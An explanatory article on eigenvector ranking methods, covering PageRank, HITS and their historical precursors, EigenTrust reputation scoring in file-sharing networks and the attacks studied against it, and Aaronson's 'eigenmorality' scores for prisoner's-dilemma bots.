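# Eigenvector methods for ranking trust and moral standing among agents

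## How can agents be ranked by the opinions of high-ranked agents?

Eigenvector ranking is a family of methods that score the members of a group by their opinions of one another, giving more weight to the opinions of high-scoring members. The members are called agents, and an agent is anything that gives or receives a score, such as a person, a web page, a computer in a file-sharing network, a program, or an AI model. The best-known method is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 and built into the Google search engine. Closely related methods rank scientific journals, chess players, football teams, and schoolchildren, and at least one computer scientist has proposed ranking people by moral goodness in the same way.

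All of these methods start from a definition that looks circular. *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010), a survey of the method and its ancestors, gives the version for the web: a page is important if other important pages link to it. Scoring a page therefore requires the scores of the pages that link to it, which in turn require the scores of the pages that link to them, and these chains often lead back to the original page. Counting links avoids this problem, but it gives a link from an obscure page as much weight as a link from a famous one, which the definition is meant to prevent.

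Iteration avoids the circularity. Every agent starts with the same score, and each round applies the definition to the previous round's scores to get new ones, so no round depends on its own results. If another round would leave the scores unchanged, they satisfy the definition exactly and are a fixed point of the rule.

### Three agents by hand

Take three agents. A splits its trust equally between B and C, B gives all of its trust to C, and C gives all of its trust to A. Each starts with a score of one third. In every round each agent passes its whole score on to the agents it trusts, in proportion to the trust. After one round A holds the third that C had, B holds half of A's third, and C holds the other half plus everything B had, which comes to one half. Later rounds overshoot and correct:

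| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 8 | 0.396 | 0.208 | 0.396 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At the limit, A has 0.4, B has 0.2 and C has 0.4. Another round leaves these scores unchanged, because A receives C's 0.4, B receives half of A's 0.4, and C receives 0.2 from each of the others.

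A simple count of supporters gives a different order. C has two supporters, while A and B have one each. But A's one supporter is C, and C gives its whole score to A, so A scores the same as C and twice as much as B.

### The same calculation as a matrix

For larger groups, the opinions are easier to handle in a table called the trust matrix. The entry in row i, column j is how much agent i trusts agent j (or links to it, or cooperates with it). In the example, A's row is (0, ½, ½), B's is (0, 0, 1) and C's is (1, 0, 0). This matrix is normalised, meaning that each row adds up to 1. Dividing each row by its total normalises any trust matrix that has no empty rows.

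Normalising gives every agent the same total trust to distribute, so nobody can raise a friend's score just by reporting bigger numbers. But it also loses information. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) concede in their paper on EigenTrust, a reputation score for file-sharing networks, that the entries become purely relative, so an agent that finds everybody mediocre produces the same row as one that finds everybody excellent.

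Write the matrix as C (no relation to agent C) and the scores as a row of numbers, t. One round of updating is then the multiplication tC, and the fixed point is the t for which

t = tC.

Agent j's score is tⱼ = t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ, the sum of the trust that all agents place in j, with each agent's trust weighted by that agent's own score.

Multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix usually changes the proportions among them. A row whose proportions do not change is an eigenvector of the matrix (strictly a left eigenvector, because the row is on the left), and the factor by which the row grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. So t = tC requires an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, which a matrix may not have. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, describe two ways to solve this. One is to normalise the rows, which guarantees that 1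 is an eigenvalue. The other, which Phillip Bonacich suggested in 1972, is to require only that each agent's score be proportional to the weighted sum of its supporters' scores, λt = tC, where λ is an eigenvalue of C. This loses little, because a ranking depends only on the proportions among the scores.

The ranking uses the matrix's leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Repeated updating finds it, a technique called power iteration. One can normally write any starting scores as a mixture of eigenvectors. Each round multiplies every eigenvector in the mixture by its own eigenvalue, so the one with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. In a normalised matrix the largest eigenvalue is 1. In the three-agent example the other two eigenvalues have size 0.71, so the error halves about every two rounds.

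### The score as time spent

Franceschet describes another way to interpret the same scores. A "random surfer" starts on an arbitrary web page and keeps clicking links at random forever. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

The scores in the example can be found without iteration by considering a walk that starts at A and repeatedly moves to an agent whom the current agent trusts, chosen at random in proportion to the trust. Half the time the walk goes from A to C and back to A, which takes two steps. The other half it goes through B and then C, which takes three, so a round trip averages 2.5 steps. Each round trip visits A once, C once, and B half the time on average. Dividing these visits by 2.5 gives scores of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for B.

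The random-walk interpretation is useful later because it turns questions about scores into questions about where a walker can go and where it can get stuck.

### When a unique answer exists

The Perron–Frobenius theorem gives conditions under which the scores must settle, and settle on the same values from different starting scores. Oskar Perron proved it in 1907 for matrices with only positive entries, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912 to many matrices that contain zeros.

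Frobenius's condition is that the matrix be irreducible, meaning that a chain of trust leads from every agent to every other agent. If the matrix also has no negative entries, it has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive. The corresponding eigenvalue is at least as large in absolute value as any other, and its only eigenvectors are multiples of this one. Every agent therefore has a positive score, and the scores are unique up to scale.

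Power iteration can still fail, because another eigenvalue can tie with the leading one in absolute value. In the simplest case, two agents trust only each other. Their matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and unequal starting scores swap back and forth forever. To rule this out, the matrix must also be primitive, meaning that for some fixed number of steps, every agent can reach every agent, including itself, in exactly that many steps. Every other eigenvalue is then strictly smaller in absolute value than the leading one (*Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods*, 2016). An irreducible matrix is primitive if the lengths of all its loops of trust have a greatest common divisor of 1 (*Branching Ratios of Input Trees for Directed Multigraphs*, 2025). The three agents' matrix meets this condition because they form a loop of length two (A, C, A) and a loop of length three (A, B, C, A).

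### Restarts and PageRank

The web does not meet these conditions. Many pages have no outgoing links, and Franceschet reports that the web falls into four large regions that surfers cannot all reach from one another. Brin and Page's remedy was to let the surfer get bored. At each step, with a fixed probability a, the surfer abandons the links and jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. Call a the restart probability. PageRank's equation is

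t = (1 − a)tC + ap,

where p is the list of chances that a restart lands on each agent. In standard PageRank p is the same for all n pages, so page j has the score

tⱼ = a/n + (1 − a)(t₁c₁ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ).

Most of the literature writes the formula with a "damping factor" d, which is 1 − a. Brin and Page suggested d = 0.85, so a is 0.15 and the surfer jumps about once every six or seven steps. A page with no outgoing links has an empty row in the matrix, so it is usually treated as linking to every page equally.

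Because a restart can land anywhere, every page can now reach every other in a single step. Every entry of the matrix that includes the restarts is therefore positive, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem applies in its strongest form. Restarts also multiply every eigenvalue except the leading one by 1 − a, so the error shrinks roughly as 0.85 raised to the number of rounds, however large the web is. By Franceschet's figures, 43 rounds give three digits of accuracy and 142 give ten. *Information Ranking and Power Laws on Trees* (2009) reports that Brin and Page could rank 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-size workstation.

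Restarts do change the answer, though. With a = 0.15 the three agents score about 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397, so C now edges ahead of A. The cause becomes visible when one writes the solution as a sum:

t = a(p + (1 − a)pC + (1 − a)²pC² + …).

Each successive term represents trust that has passed along one more link since the last restart, and it counts for 15% less than the term before. A was strong because of trust it received indirectly, through C, and indirect trust now counts slightly less. Raising a makes the calculation faster and more stable but moves everyone's score closer to p. At a = 1, the links have no effect.

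The restart distribution p doesn't have to be uniform either. A designer can send restarts only to agents trusted in advance, known as seeds, as EigenTrust does with its "pre-trusted peers". The choice of p determines where all the trust in the system originally comes from.

### Hubs and authorities

PageRank treats links as direct endorsements between pages. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist working on web search at the same time, thought this was the wrong model of the web. Honda's home page does not link to Toyota's, and search engines do not link to their rivals. The strongest pages on a topic may be connected only through obscure pages that list them together. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, Kleinberg therefore gave every page two scores, one as a *hub* and one as an *authority*. A good hub links to many good authorities, and a good authority has links from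 many good hubs.

Each round of the calculation first sets every page's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, then sets its hub score to the sum of the new authority scores of the pages it links to, and rescales both lists. If A is the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j when page i links to page j, and 0 otherwise, the authority scores converge to the leading eigenvector of AᵀA and the hub scores to that of AAᵀ (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped). About 20 rounds were enough in Kleinberg's experiments.

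The method, usually known as HITS, also differs from PageRank in scope. PageRank scores the whole web once, regardless of the query. Kleinberg took the top 200 or so results of an ordinary text search, added pages that they linked to or that linked to them, and scored only that set, typically 1,000 to 5,000 pages. For the query "java", the pages with the most incoming links in the set included two good Java sites, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. The five pages that HITS scored highest as authorities were all about Java. Franceschet notes that HITS is vulnerable to spam. Getting other people to link to a page is hard, but anyone can make their own page a good hub by adding links to famous pages. Its links then raise the authority of whatever else it points to.

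### Chess players, schoolchildren and committees

*Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces the idea to chess. In 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed rescoring tournaments by giving each player the scores of the opponents they had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with. In 1895 the mathematician Edmund Landau pointed out that the ranking depended on how many times one repeated the procedure, and proposed looking for scores whose proportions another round would not change. Such scores form an eigenvector, although nobody had yet proved the theorem that shows when a sensible one exists. In 1915 Landau gave an example, from correspondence with Perron, in which small changes to the matrix produced paradoxical results.

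Sociologists later developed the idea independently. In 1949, John Seeley was studying which children in a group liked which others, and objected that counting how often a child was chosen ignores how popular the choosers are. According to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), Seeley normalised the rows of the "I like him" matrix and used the leading left eigenvector of the result, which is PageRank without restarts. Teh-Hsing Wei's 1952 thesis reinvented Landau's method to rank sports teams, and Maurice Kendall made it known in 1955.

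*A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* (Katz, 1953) proposes an index that allows for "who chooses as well as how many choose". It adds up chains of choices, with longer chains counting for less. In Katz's worked example, six people vote on a question that might be who in the group really knows what is going on. F gets four votes, D gets three and A only two, but A's two come from F and D. When each extra link halves a chain's weight, A moves from third place to first, at 0.47 against 0.45 for F and 0.41 for D. B, C and E tie on a simple count, with one vote each. E's vote comes from D, so E scores 0.22, while B and C have only each other's votes and score 0.04 each.

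In 1965 Charles Hubbell added a fixed amount of status from outside the group, which serves the same purpose as p in PageRank. He also allowed negative endorsements, and under his rule praise from someone with negative status lowers your own. Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin applied the circular definition to scientific journals in 1976. Vigna sorts most of these methods by whether they normalise the rows and whether they discount long chains. Landau did neither, Seeley normalised, Katz discounted, and PageRank does both. So little of PageRank's mathematics was new in 1998, and *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) argues that it developed from citation analysis and that Brin and Page did not fully reveal its origins. Their contribution was to apply the method to the web and show that the calculation was feasible at that scale.

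### Importance, trustworthiness, goodness

Katz remarked that status in such a study is "defined by the question asked of the members of the group". This is true of every method above. The arithmetic is the same whatever the matrix entries record, so a leading eigenvector can represent quite different things, and it is easy to confuse them.

PageRank measures importance in the sense of attention, and the link data support little more than that. Kleinberg treats a link as a judgment in the target's favour, but admits that many links are for navigation and others are paid advertisements. A page will also score well if thousands of people link to it to denounce it.

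Calling an agent trustworthy is a stronger claim than calling it important. In EigenTrust the entries record whether past downloads from a peer were satisfactory, so a high score is supposed to predict that the next download will be too. The method relies on an assumption, which Kamvar and colleagues state openly, that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably also rate other peers truthfully. Ranking by importance doesn't need this assumption. It is plausible for ordinary users but much less so for someone trying to cheat the system, who can easily gain influence over the ratings by supplying good files.

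*Eigenmorality* (Aaronson, 2014) defines a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones, and proposes to resolve the circularity with the same linear algebra. A web page's score depends on which pages link to it, whereas a person's score here depends on whom that person cooperates with, much as a chess player's tournament score depends on whom the player beat. The eigenvector is therefore taken from the other side of the matrix, so each agent's score is the sum, along its own row, of how much it cooperates with every other agent times that agent's score. PageRank relies on normalising the rows, but doing so here would make the scores useless. Each agent's score would become an average of the scores of those it cooperates with, and giving every agent the same score satisfies that equation however the agents have behaved.

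## How does EigenTrust score peers, and how well did it hold up?

Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, where users download files directly from one another's computers, called peers. In 2003 anyone could join these networks anonymously, and some peers answered almost every search with a decoy, a broken or mislabeled file. Blocking individual decoys didn't help because a peer could produce an unlimited number of them, so EigenTrust scores the peers instead. It is a useful test of eigenvector ranking because some users want to cheat. Kamvar and colleagues listed six kinds of attack and simulated four of them, and other researchers have kept attacking it since.

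### From download records to scores

After each download, a peer records whether the file was satisfactory. Peer i's raw opinion of peer j, written sᵢⱼ, is the number of satisfactory downloads from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. EigenTrust replaces negative opinions with zero and then normalises the row:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / (max(sᵢ₁, 0) + … + max(sᵢₙ, 0)).

Suppose a peer has received ten good files and two bad ones from W, two good ones from X, and one good and six bad from Y, and has never dealt with Z. Its raw opinions are 8, 2, −5 and 0, so its row in the trust matrix is 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Y, which sent mostly bad files, gets the same score as Z, a stranger. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information. Inexperienced peers also get a surprising amount of influence, because normalised opinions are only relative. A peer that has downloaded only one file, a good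 one from X, gives X a score of 1.0, five times what the first peer gives X for two good files.

Each peer has dealt with only a few others, so it asks the peers it trusts for their opinions, and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. Peer i's second-hand trust in peer k is

tᵢₖ = cᵢ₁c₁ₖ + cᵢ₂c₂ₖ + … + cᵢₙcₙₖ.

If W gives half of its trust to V, and X gives V none, the peer in the example trusts V at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The peer can then ask its friends' friends, and so on. If the matrix is irreducible and primitive, every peer eventually converges on the same list of scores, the leading eigenvector.

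Real download records don't meet those conditions. Some peers have no positive opinion of anyone, and attackers can form a closed group, whose members give trust only to one another, so that trust can enter but never leave. EigenTrust handles both problems with its seeds. A peer with an empty row counts as trusting the seeds, and in every round a share a of all trust returns to them. The result is PageRank's equation, t = (1 − a)tC + ap, except that p gives each seed an equal share and everyone else nothing. (Kamvar and colleagues write the scores as a column, so their version has Cᵀt in place of tC.)

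If no chain of trust leads from a seed to a group of peers, the whole group scores zero, however highly its members rate one another. Kamvar and colleagues suggest using as seeds the network's designers or its first few users, who have less reason to wreck it. They also warn that a seed belonging to a malicious group would compromise the scores, and leave the general problem of choosing seeds to later research.

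### Who does the calculation

A network like Gnutella has no central server to calculate these scores. But a peer's score depends only on the opinions and scores of the peers that have downloaded from it, so each peer could collect those and calculate its own score, round by round. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Peers might lie about their own scores, so EigenTrust gives each peer several score managers, which are other peers that calculate its score. A hash function turns the peer's address into effectively random positions in the network, and the peers that cover those positions become its managers. A peer can't arrange to manage its own score, and managers can't tell whose score they are computing. If the managers disagree, EigenTrust uses the score that the majority report.

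Kamvar and colleagues say that a cooperating group with more than 40% of the network could influence the scores despite majority voting. Their simulations go up to 70% malicious peers but assume that the managers always compute correctly, so the results above 40% show only how the formula would perform if the managers were honest.

When several peers offer a file, the downloader picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their trust scores, because always picking the top scorer would overload it. Newcomers start with a score of zero and would never be chosen under this rule, so 10% of the time the downloader picks a peer whose score is zero.

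### The 2003 simulations

The simulated networks were small, with 63 good peers in most runs, including three seeds. The attackers had a strong position, since each connected itself to the ten best-connected peers in order to receive as many searches as possible. Good peers also sent out a bad file 5% of the time by mistake, so even perfect scores could not have prevented every bad download. Kamvar and colleagues label their threat models A to F:

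| Threat model | What the attackers do | Outcome with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A: lone cheats | Always send bad files, and praise anyone else who does | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| B: collective | Always send bad files, and praise one another by arrangement | About 10% bad when 40% of peers collude, against 87% without EigenTrust |
| C: part-time cheats | Collude as in B, but send some good files | Up to 28% bad |
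| D: spies | Some send only good files and vouch for partners who send only bad ones | About 5,000 bad downloads for 500 good uploads |
| E: new identities | Send a bad file, leave, and return under a new name | Not simulated |
| F: rare harm | Send one infected file in every hundred | Not simulated |

The results for A and B are impressive, but these attackers are easy to beat because they never send a good file. No honest peer forms a positive opinion of them, so their scores stay at zero and they reach users mainly through the 10% of choices reserved for zero-score peers. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls the collusion test flawed. In Traupman's own tests, users who agreed to give one another top ratings all raised their scores, and a single user could more than double a score with 50 fake accounts. Unlike the attackers in model B, these users had already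 earned some trust, since a score of zero cannot double.

Part-time cheats earn that trust by sending good files. In a network where they made up 27% of the peers, they did the most damage when half of their files were good. But supplying good files works against an attacker's aim of ruining the network. In one run, the attackers had to supply 1,850 good files to get 5,000 bad ones downloaded. A peer that sends more bad files than good ones will also, on average, earn negative opinions from other peers, which EigenTrust counts as zeros.

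Spies avoid this constraint by supplying only good files, which gives them good records, and placing all their trust in partners who never supply good files. Attackers using spies got around 5,000 bad downloads for about 500 good uploads, while part-time cheats got about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads. Some of that difference may be due to the number of attackers, which was 40 among 103 peers in the runs with spies and 20 among 73 in the runs with part-time cheats. Even so, EigenTrust did better than choosing peers at random in every mix of spies and cheats that Kamvar and colleagues tried.

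"The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" discusses threat models E and F without simulating them, and concedes that EigenTrust alone stops neither. In E, one attacker runs thousands of fake identities, or Sybils. These can fill the pool of zero-score peers and receive nearly all the downloads reserved for that pool, which also prevents genuine newcomers from building a reputation. The paper proposes making identities harder to create, for instance by asking each new user to read text in an image, which computers could not do at the time.

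Model F works because EigenTrust counts bad files without regard to how much harm each one does. The virus-spreader would earn a raw opinion of 99 − 1 = 98 from a user who had downloaded 100 of its files. An average honest peer in the simulations, which makes mistakes 5% of the time, would earn only 95 − 5 = 90. Kamvar and colleagues reply that people used these networks mostly to trade music and video, so viruses were not the main problem.

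### Good files, false ratings

The spies violate EigenTrust's assumption that peers who supply genuine files also rate truthfully. EigenTrust relies on this because a peer's score determines both how often others download from it and how much its ratings count. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) describes the same weakness in reputation systems that weight raters by their own reputations.

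EigenTrust's equation shows how much trust spies can pass to the cheats they vouch for. Let S be the spies' combined score, B the cheats' combined score, and a the probability of a restart. Honest peers give the cheats no trust, the spies give them all of theirs, and the cheats trust only one another. At the fixed point B = (1 − a)(S + B), so B = S(1 − a)/a. If a is 0.15, as in PageRank, the cheats have 5.7 times the spies' combined score. Restarts reduce a closed group's score to zero if no outsider trusts it, but any trust that enters the group passes between members several times before a restart removes it.

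In 2007 Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, reran the tests on the same simulation model, this time with 100 good peers, five seeds, and an honest error rate of 2%. These are the percentages of downloads that were bad:

| Attackers as a share of peers | A: lone cheats | B: collective | C: part-time cheats | D: spies | D, with a dishonesty score added |
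|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| 25% | 7 | 7 | 11 | 39 | 3 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 10 | 22 | 56 | 2 |
| 70% | 14 | 15.5 | 25 | 60 | 2 |

EigenTrust held up against lone cheats and collectives, as it had in 2003, but the spies did far more damage. When they and their partners made up a tenth of the network, nearly a quarter of downloads were bad.

The last column shows the effect of scoring peers separately as raters. Donato and colleagues first give each peer a "badness" score, the sum of the negative opinions of it, weighted by the EigenTrust scores of the peers who hold them. A rater's "dishonesty" is then the total badness of the peers it has assessed. A spy has no badness, because it never sends a bad file, but the peers it vouches for have high badness scores. The method wrongly penalises some good peers, though Donato and colleagues could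 keep such errors below 3% by adjusting the thresholds. The low figures in that column probably overstate how well the method works, because Donato and colleagues were testing their own fix and their spies praised only cheats.

Another defence gives more weight to raters whose past ratings agree with one's own. Hoffman and colleagues describe a system of this kind, Credence, which people could actually use as an add-on to LimeWire, a program for the Gnutella network. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, tested the idea against spies in a network of 60 good peers, 20 spies and 20 cheats. Some of them had worked on rivals to EigenTrust, which is worth bearing in mind. They compared EigenTrust with BetaTrust, which doesn't pass trust along chains at all, and with ServiceTrust++, which uses similarity between raters to limit how far trust spreads:

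| System | Good services the attackers supplied | Bad services they got through | Bad services when spies rated honestly 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaTrust | 1,332 | 774 | 886 |
| EigenTrust | 777 | 1,488 | 1,978 |
| ServiceTrust++ | 164 | 173 | 1,147 |

Spies got almost twice as many bad services through under EigenTrust as under BetaTrust, while supplying fewer good ones, as one would expect if spying works because peers pass trust along. BetaTrust is not better in general, however, because it failed against the lone cheats and simple collectives that EigenTrust blocks. ServiceTrust++ nearly stopped the spies until they started rating honestly a fifth of the time. As spies rate more honestly, their ratings come to resemble those of good peers, and similarity no longer identifies them.

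Spies also succeed outside file sharing. *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) reports a simulation of services sold between consumers, in which EigenTrust detected neither part-time cheats nor spies. Their scores rose rapidly after they began to attack. EigenTrust does better against cruder attacks. *Let Your CyberAlter Ego Share Information and Manage Spam* describes a simulated spam filter that relies on users' shared blacklists. Malicious users blacklisted legitimate messages from popular mailing lists, and EigenTrust reduced the damage they did.

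### High scores and good conduct

Even without spies, a high EigenTrust score doesn't necessarily mean a good record. Traupman simulated an online market in which 95% of users were honest, behaving well 98% of the time on average, and the rest behaved well only 2% of the time. No score cutoff separated the two groups. Scores grew roughly with the number of successful transactions, so honest newcomers scored about as low as dishonest users. The seeds had a large head start, and dishonest seeds outscored inexperienced honest users.

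This matters less when a downloader chooses among several peers offering the same file, which is the choice EigenTrust was designed for. But a buyer in a market often has to decide whether one seller is safe, and a relative score is a poor guide to that.

EigenTrust also doesn't distinguish a vote cast today from one cast a year ago, as Hoffman and colleagues note. If a user has recorded 200 more good files than bad from a peer, that peer can send the user 100 bad files in a row and still keep half of its credit.

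### A test on real traffic

The attackers in all these tests behaved as the researchers programmed them to. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, by Lian, Zhang and colleagues, used records of real attackers. A team at Peking University ran Maze, a Chinese file-sharing network whose central server logged every transfer. Over about a month in early 2005, more than 161,000 users took part in more than 32 million transfers.

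Maze, which did not use EigenTrust, gave users 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and deducted at most one point for each megabyte they downloaded, so two friends could both gain points by swapping the same files repeatedly. More points meant faster downloads. The researchers searched the logs for signs of this, such as large files sent repeatedly between the same two users (one user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times), and for groups of accounts on one machine that downloaded from a single user and then vanished. They identified 14 likely colluders, though they could not prove intent.

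They then calculated the EigenTrust scores that Maze's users would have had, with ten well-known users from its online forum as seeds and a = 0.1. Among the roughly 9,600 heaviest uploaders, the scores fell into two bands, one about a thousand times higher than the other. Some of the known colluders were among the 551 peers in the low band, but many others were in the high band, so the bands did not separate colluders from other peers.

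One of these, whom the researchers call Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, nearly all of it to colluding partners. One of the seeds had also downloaded 734 kilobytes from Larry, less than a single song. That download raised Larry's score about eightfold and his rank from 1,905th to 334th. It had such a large effect because the seed, though a huge uploader, had downloaded only 124 megabytes that month. Normalising gives every peer the same total trust to distribute, so the seed gave a lot of trust for each kilobyte it downloaded.

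The low band also contained an apparently honest user, "Wayne", who had served 722 others on 614 machines. Most of them were at Wayne's own university, where fast local connections encouraged people to download from one another. The university's users had downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside but uploaded only 172 gigabytes in return. They therefore received little trust from outsiders and gave them much more, so everyone at the university scored badly, including those who had contributed a lot.

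The Maze results are an imperfect test of EigenTrust as designed. The Maze logs contain no ratings, so Lian and colleagues used the volume that a peer downloaded as its trust in the uploader, and a pair of colluders swapping DVD images therefore appeared to trust each other very highly. On the other hand, these colluders were trying to earn Maze points and had no reason to manipulate an EigenTrust score. People who knew that one small download by a seed could raise their score so much would presumably have tried to get one, which in a file-sharing network mostly requires having a file the seed wants.

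The university's low scores depend less on how one measures trust. In *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012) trace a similar problem to the seeds. Peers close to a seed outrank peers further away, which disadvantages separate communities and gives attackers a target. Chiluka and colleagues propose letting each user choose personal seeds from a social network, and report that this outperformed EigenTrust in their simulations. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) note that researchers still often use EigenTrust as a benchmark, and also consider the advantage it gives to seeds a major drawback.

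EigenTrust is still available as software. Karma3 Labs' *Local Trust*, a documentation page for one version, says that negative opinions still become zero, and suggests that applications that need to express distrust try computing two EigenTrust scores, one positive and one negative. The page also says the 2003 paper showed that treating peers as untrusted by default is effective at "detecting and thwarting Sybil attacks". But Kamvar and colleagues did not simulate a flood of fake identities, and their proposed defense against one was to make identities harder to create.

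## Can "cooperate with the good" be computed as a moral score?

One can check EigenTrust's scores by seeing whether a peer's next file is good or bad. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's eigenmorality uses a similar calculation to score people's morality, but no later event shows whether a score was right. It defines a moral person, circularly, as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

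Aaronson had the idea around 1997, as a 16-year-old student impressed by Kleinberg's hubs and authorities, but never wrote the code. Everyone would start with the same number of "morality credits", and repeated updating would lead to an eigenvector of the cooperation matrix. An agent's score is the sum of how much it cooperates with every agent, weighted by the recipient's score, so it depends on how the agent treats others, not how they treat it.

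Aaronson points out that the definition leaves a lot open, including whether failing to donate to starving children counts as refusing to cooperate with them, and whether sheltering a burglar counts against someone who didn't know about the burglary. And if a score is a sum over all of a person's dealings, a surgeon who murdered a child could still score well for having saved many lives. Aaronson set these questions aside to see whether the circular definition could work even on its own terms.

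### A tournament of bots

Tyler Singer-Clark, a former undergraduate advisee of Aaronson's at MIT, tried computing such a score in the prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" has an exact meaning. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. In the iterated version, the same two players meet many times and remember what happened, so they can reward and punish each other.

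Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs, or bots, to play this game in a tournament. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and from then on copies its opponent's last move. Singer-Clark's tournament included tit-for-tat, several variants of it, other well-known strategies, and bots that always cooperate, always defect, or choose at random.

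In *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, Singer-Clark (2014) measured how morally bots behaved, rather than how many points they earned, as researchers usually do. He calculated several scores because not everyone accepts the same moral code. The entry in row i, column j of the cooperation matrix is the share of rounds in which bot i cooperated with bot j.

A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the bots' designers were trying to win points and didn't know anyone would grade their bots on morality. Aaronson thought this was fair, but replied that at least half the bots, including the random one, weren't designed to win points either.

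A more serious limitation is that each bot saw only its own matches. It couldn't learn how its partner treated anyone else, so its designer couldn't have made it follow Aaronson's definition. If a partner cooperated with the bot but with no one else, the bot would have classed that partner as good.

### Eigenjesus and eigenmoses

The entries of the cooperation matrix run from 0 to 1. Singer-Clark and Aaronson calculated one score, eigenjesus, directly from these entries. They calculated a second, eigenmoses, after rescaling the entries to run from −1 to 1, so that a bot that always defects against a partner gets an entry of −1 instead of 0.

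The change of scale matters because it allows negative scores. Under eigenjesus, no score is below zero, so cooperating with a bad agent may add very little to your score but never lowers it. Under eigenmoses, a bad agent can have a negative score. Cooperating with it then lowers your score, because a positive entry is multiplied by a negative score, while defecting against it raises your score, because both numbers are negative.

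Aaronson illustrates the choice with a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber. She may deserve praise for loving him despite what he does, or blame for making his life of crime more comfortable. Eigenjesus raises her score slightly, and eigenmoses lowers it. One commenter objected to eigenmoses, arguing that refusing to cooperate with a wrongdoer doesn't directly make anyone else happier.

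The bot that always cooperates necessarily came first under eigenjesus. Its row contains only 1s, the highest possible entry, and no score is negative, so no other bot's weighted sum can be larger. The bot that always defects has a row of 0s and scores zero. Tit-for-tat came somewhere in the middle, below its more generous variants.

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row, ranked first under eigenmoses. Tit-for-tat came sixth, and always-cooperate ranked below the median. Tit-for-two-tats probably did well because it kept cooperating with decent bots after isolated defections but stopped cooperating with persistent defectors.

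Always-defect came last again, though this time that wasn't mathematically guaranteed, because a bot could do worse by defecting against good bots and cooperating with bad ones. Always-cooperate and always-defect must get equal and opposite scores, since one has a row of 1s and the other a row of −1s. Always-cooperate's score is proportional to the sum of all the bots' scores, so it depends on how good the bots are overall.

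### Four bots by hand

*Calculate Morality Metrics*, a documentation page for the Python library Axelrod, shows where these numbers come from with a smaller example, a tournament of four bots. One of them, Grudger, cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. The page also gives two simpler scores from Singer-Clark's report: the share of rounds in which a bot cooperated, and the share of matches in which it cooperated at least as often as its opponent (the "good-partner" rating).

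| Bot | Cooperation rate | Good-partner rating | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always-defect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Three bots tie for first place under eigenjesus. They differ only in how they treat always-defect, which scores zero, so cooperating with it adds nothing to a bot's score.

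Under eigenmoses, always-cooperate has a score of a, always-defect has −a, and tit-for-tat and Grudger each have b. Each bot also counts as having played itself. Always-cooperate earns a from itself, loses a by cooperating with always-defect, and earns 2b from the other two, for a total of 2b. Ignoring the first round, in which it cooperates with everyone, tit-for-tat earns a by cooperating with always-cooperate, another a by defecting against always-defect, and 2b from itself and Grudger, for a total of 2a + 2b. The scores must be proportional to these totals, so a is about 0.62 times b.

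Without always-defect in the tournament, all three cooperative bots would have cooperated in every round and scored the same. With one copy of always-defect, always-cooperate scores 62% as much as tit-for-tat, and with two copies it scores 46% as much, although it plays the same way in all three tournaments.

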